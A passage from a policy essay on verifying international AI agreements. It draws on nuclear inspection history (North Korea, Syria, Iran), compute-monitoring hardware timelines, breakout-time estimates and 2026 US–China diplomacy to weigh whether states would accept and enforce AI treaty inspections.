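The paper calls the layers "largely independent". That seems right for a whistleblower and a power meter, but less so for re-running, network taps and signed reports, which all need somebody to judge whether code is doing what its owner says. A government that found a good way to disguise a training run as permitted research might defeat all three at once.

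### What people would tell

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends narrow whistleblower programmes, in which staff report suspected violations in confidence to a designated body. Staff can describe things no instrument picks up, such as a project nobody mentions in writing. The main risk to the owner is that staff will also reveal legitimate secrets.

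Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 64%. With five people, it is 10%. A large training run needs engineers, electricians and people to replace broken chips, although many of them may never learn what the run is for.

People in a dictatorship don't decide independently whether to leak, because they all fear the same police. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme to employ tens of thousands. By the arithmetic above, a leak should have come within months, but the West learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An AI agreement would have some advantages over that convention, which had no inspectors and gave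 Soviet scientists nobody they could safely tell.

Inspectors could also interview engineers without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask several engineers separately what ran on a cluster last week, why it stopped on Thursday and who approved the restart, and then compare their answers with the log. An invented project is hard to keep consistent in that much detail. Baker and his co-authors think better lie detection might help one day, but they warn that governments could abuse it. Interviews also have a weakness that power meters don't, because engineers can be intimidated.

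### How long it would take

Ansari finds that the hardware methods most useful for checking a treaty between rivals, such as meters in the chip and proofs of training, tend to be the least developed of the 20. The EU, the United States and Britain have all discussed or adopted rules for large models, but none has an independent technical way to check the training figures that companies report.

Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a meter, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have one. If work started at the beginning of 2027, such chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that by then production may have spread to more companies and countries, and governments may no longer be able to get the meters into nearly every chip.

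Other specialists are more hopeful about equipment placed around the chip. Plan A expects its monitoring equipment to take a year or two. Baker and his co-authors give no date, but they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they say a determined state will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, but still found agreements that states could plausibly verify with enough preparation. Pessimism matters most for methods that rely on the chip's own security. If inspectors assume that the other side can extract any key and alter any chip, they can put little trust in signed reports, but they can still re-run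 computations on a jointly guarded cluster and use meters they installed themselves.

How soon suitable hardware is ready also depends on the standard engineers aim for. Ansari argues that governance hardware needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. A chip in a sealed case monitored by a camera could therefore be good enough years before a tamper-proof chip exists.

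## Would states accept inspections and act on violations?

Inspectors can report a broken seal or a power reading that doesn't match the log, but governments must decide how to respond. Inspectors have reported several serious nuclear and chemical violations since the early 1990s. Governments have usually responded slowly, and the violating country has often had a powerful ally.

### North Korea and Syria

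The IAEA caught North Korea in a false declaration within months of starting work there. In 1992 the country declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from surfaces at the laboratory and worked out when the plutonium in it had been purified. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, which purification removes, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the plutonium was last purified. The samples gave several dates, so North Korea had purified plutonium more than once.

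In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. The United States then negotiated a deal, signed in 1994, under which North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

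Detection had some effect, since the freeze kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods out of the reprocessing plant for most of a decade. But the freeze lasted only as long as both governments preferred it to the alternative.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA had never visited. The United States shared its intelligence about the site the following April. When inspectors got there in June 2008, Syria had already cleared the rubble and put up a new building, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further visits. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

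The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had similar trouble. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish violators. The OPCW can remove a member, but both depend largely on the Security Council and individual governments for serious penalties. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia supported Syria and blocked tougher action in the Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but according to Wasil there was no official OPCW investigation.

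This is a problem for an AI agreement that relies on the Security Council, because the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI chips, both have a veto there. Each could block action against itself, whereas Syria had to rely on Russia's veto.

### Iran before and after the strikes

Outside pressure worked better on Iran, at least for a while. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant. Inspectors confirmed violations, the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly found Iran within those limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

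Inspectors had also been investigating traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared since 2018, and were asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 began another war, which caused further damage.

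Before the strikes, inspectors could state Iran's stock of 60%-enriched uranium to the nearest hundred grams (440.9 kg). About 42 kg of this material contains a significant quantity of uranium-235 (25 kg), so the stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran now knows where all of it is. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

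Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but haven't returned to the bombed sites. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes a November report in which the agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. The agency suggested small technical steps towards a return. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants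 since June 2025, but the uranium remains unaccounted for.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the nuclear material. MIRI's agreement, which allows military action against a data centre as a late resort, would carry the same risk, because a government whose data centres had been bombed would have little reason to let inspectors count the remaining chips.

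### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to build a weapon once it decides to. Negotiators usually count only the slowest stage, which is producing enough material for one bomb. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having that much material, so that other governments would have time to respond.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A plant that starts from natural uranium needs about 5,400 units to produce one significant quantity at 90% enrichment. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each good for about 0.9 units a year, so the job would have taken some 14 months. Starting from uranium already at 60% takes about 60 units, which the same machines would finish in five days. Most of the effort goes into the early stages, when the plant removes nearly all the uranium-238. The size of the 60% stock therefore matters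 more than the number of centrifuges.

A trained AI model is a bit like the 60% stock, because most of the work has already been done. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the much stronger R1 using about 5% of the chip-hours that V3 had needed. If a country had a model just below the permitted limit when it left an agreement, it might need little more training to exceed that limit.

Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks breakout times for AI could be very short. He writes that the most dangerous activities might take months, but a specific, important change could take hours, minutes or even seconds, and nobody knows yet which is typical. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI. He considers chips easier to monitor than nuclear material, and he expects most countries to agree on some basic rules, such as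 keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons. He worries about what he calls the "last mile". Inspectors could monitor the ten largest data centres quite well, but they would struggle to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down the automation of its own research.

Brundage sees the same gap in Iran. Governments broadly agreed on how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might one day cover part of the last mile, but doesn't claim to know for which risks.

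A state that expels inspectors from an enrichment plant still has to finish enriching its uranium, which takes days or months depending on its stock, and then turn it into metal parts, which the IAEA expects to take another one to three weeks if the rest of the bomb is ready. Other governments at least know what the next steps are. A state that expels inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s can start a forbidden training run the same day. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the run would pass MIRI's absolute limit in seven hours and match Grok 4's training in about 145 days. The IAEA's board took 15 months to get from its finding on Iran to its report to the Security Council, which is long enough for the data centre to complete three training runs the size of Grok 4's.

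The data centre would in some ways be easier for outsiders to monitor and disrupt than a stock of uranium, which needs no electricity and can sit in a tunnel for years. The data centre needs nearly 130 megawatts, not counting cooling, so outsiders could probably tell by satellite whether it was still running, and foreign suppliers could stop sending replacement chips. But a finished model fits on a portable drive, and bombing the data centre after the training run ended would destroy only one copy.

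### From an anomaly to a violation

Somebody with authority has to decide that an odd result is a violation, and they can always delay that decision. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the board has a lot of discretion over when a breach becomes reportable and how long to hold back the report. The board held back its report on Iran in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, then voted for it on 9 September 2026 by 23 to three, with Russia and China among those against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called this "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would stop the Council from acting, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

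The 2015 deal included a way around the veto. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" clause in 2025. It worked as designed, although Russia and China disputed its legality. However, it didn't get the inspectors back in. An AI agreement could use a similar clause for its lighter penalties, but the United States and China would probably be reluctant to sign anything that let a rival trigger heavy penalties just by complaining.

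Governments can also agree completely about the evidence and still want different responses. Suppose that acting on a false alarm would do an amount of harm C, and that ignoring a real violation would do harm H. Acting then makes sense if the probability of a violation is greater than

C ÷ (C + H)

A government that considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a mistaken attack should act when the probability of a violation reaches 1%, while one that considers them equally bad should wait until it is above 50%. Better sensors would help both governments estimate the probability, but would not remove this difference, which comes from the older disagreement over how dangerous advanced AI is.

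A cheaper response makes it easier to act on weak evidence. At the rental price assumed earlier, switching off 20,000 H100s for three days while inspectors investigate an anomaly would cost about $2 million. Two rival governments could plausibly agree to do that on suspicion alone, especially if the accuser had to pay when the suspicion proved wrong.

Plan A lets each country disable the other's chips, which is a drastic response to a violation, and offers few milder steps to take first. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines an episode that the plan sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic asks whether the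 plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does.

The critic also thinks that the threat to destroy chips would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Both sides in a nuclear standoff know that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning that AI development had become dangerous would be more like an uncertain judgment from experts who disagree. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might also gain by triggering the mutual destruction of chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

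One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The author thought open research plus the threat to chips would be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to "muddle through" each dispute. That may well be true once the deal exists, but the reply does little to address the critic's main concern, which is that neither government would sign the deal in this form.

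Other critics of Plan A have pointed out that people must still interpret the evidence. Somebody has to judge, usually under great pressure, whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error or part of a secret project. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and officials who approve a risky model because they want the project to succeed. In these scenarios the monitoring works, but the people in charge explain away the warning. A defender could reply that governments needn't be honest if they would lose their chips for cheating. That is a good answer to deliberate cheating, but a weaker one when an official sincerely interprets an ambiguous result in the government's favor.

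### What governments did in 2026

Much of the pressure to slow down in 2026 came from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development, in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

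President Trump doesn't, but on 29 September leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI joined him in signing a White House Accord, whose text Zvi reproduces. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." Zvi thinks the most valuable line is one that has the companies meet regularly to set standards, because it makes them less afraid that doing so would break competition law. The accord offers very little basis for international verification, because each company works with its own auditor and no foreign government sees the results.

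The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu wondered whether the agreement's text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other.

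Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries. Before their talks, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi called for cooperation. Fox News later reported that Trump had said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump's position may be more flexible than his speech suggests, or just less settled.

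The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The agreement would also be extremely hard to verify, because an officer counts as involved whether they spend an hour studying a recommendation or approve it in two seconds.

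In the same week, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips through data centres in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump had earlier put off tougher limits. Asked how hard to press Beijing, he said you wouldn't want to insult China just before going there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, off a trade blacklist. If Washington hesitates like this over its own rules, which need nobody else's consent, it would probably hesitate more over a treaty violation just before a summit.

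China has its own reasons to distrust monitoring. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American politicians for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. Negotiators who want location checks in an agreement will have to address this objection, most likely by letting both countries examine the hardware and run the servers together.

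In the same month China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised shared standards and wider access to AI for developing countries, so it resembles the IAEA's promotion of nuclear power more than its inspections. In the summer of 2026 Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which could include verification, but China hasn't offered to open its data centres to foreign inspectors.

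### Who would gain from joining

| State | Reasons to join | Reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Fear of losing control of AI; fear that the follower will steal or sabotage its work | A deal gives up the lead; inspectors see the most valuable secrets |
| Close follower | An enforced tie is better than losing | It may expect to catch up; the monitoring may depend on the leader's hardware |
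| State without frontier AI | A share of the benefits; some influence over a risk it can't otherwise control | It accepts limits while others keep the best models; it could earn money by hosting unmonitored chips |

A calculation shows why the first two rows are difficult to reconcile. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth nothing, and a deal is worth 50 to each side. Racing also carries a 10% chance of a disaster, which is worth −D to each side. A leader with a 70% chance of winning if there is no disaster can expect 63 − 0.1D from the race, so it should prefer the deal only if D is more than 130. The follower can expect 27 − 0.1D, so it should prefer the deal even if D is zero.

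But both sides may think they have the 70% chance, and then both will refuse unless they fear a very large disaster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, describes a similar situation, in which the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The critic of Plan A doubts that China will think it needs rescuing, since China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other areas. The author who replied conceded that this would give China less reason to want a deal, but added that it would give the United States more.

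Countries without frontier AI are roughly where the non-nuclear states were in the 1960s. The NPT offered those states help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would accept the same inspections, and many already had American protection. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their industries but not American firms, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well.

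Plan A's offer of access to models, some data centres and a share of the wealth follows the same pattern. Governments may ask for more of it in advance this time, because the nuclear powers still haven't disarmed after more than half a century. A few could insist, such as the Netherlands, which has ASML, and Malaysia and Singapore, which host large data centres. The American rule of November 2026, by contrast, imposed new restrictions on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil without giving them a say. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to those countries but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

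### Preparing before anyone agrees

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Institute for Progress recommends preparing for one anyway. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, so that governments that don't trust each other could make an agreement if they ever wanted one, and want diplomats to keep that option open. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they recommend only measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. Each measure must also target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and must not slow the spread of existing AI, penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to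 misuse.

Research on verification easily meets these criteria. It costs little compared with the chips, it restricts nobody, and rivals could try out the equipment together before an agreement took effect, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 with equipment for monitoring nuclear tests.

Governments can do some of the preparation through ordinary domestic law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those with models they use only internally, and to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from that internal use. This reporting is roughly what Triolo says a government needs before it can warn another one, although China would need an equivalent.

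Fist and colleagues also recommend extending America's lead over China to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations. Extending the lead could make a deal harder to reach. If the American chance of winning in the earlier example rose from 70% to 90%, China would have more reason to sign, but the United States would prefer the deal only if D exceeded 310.
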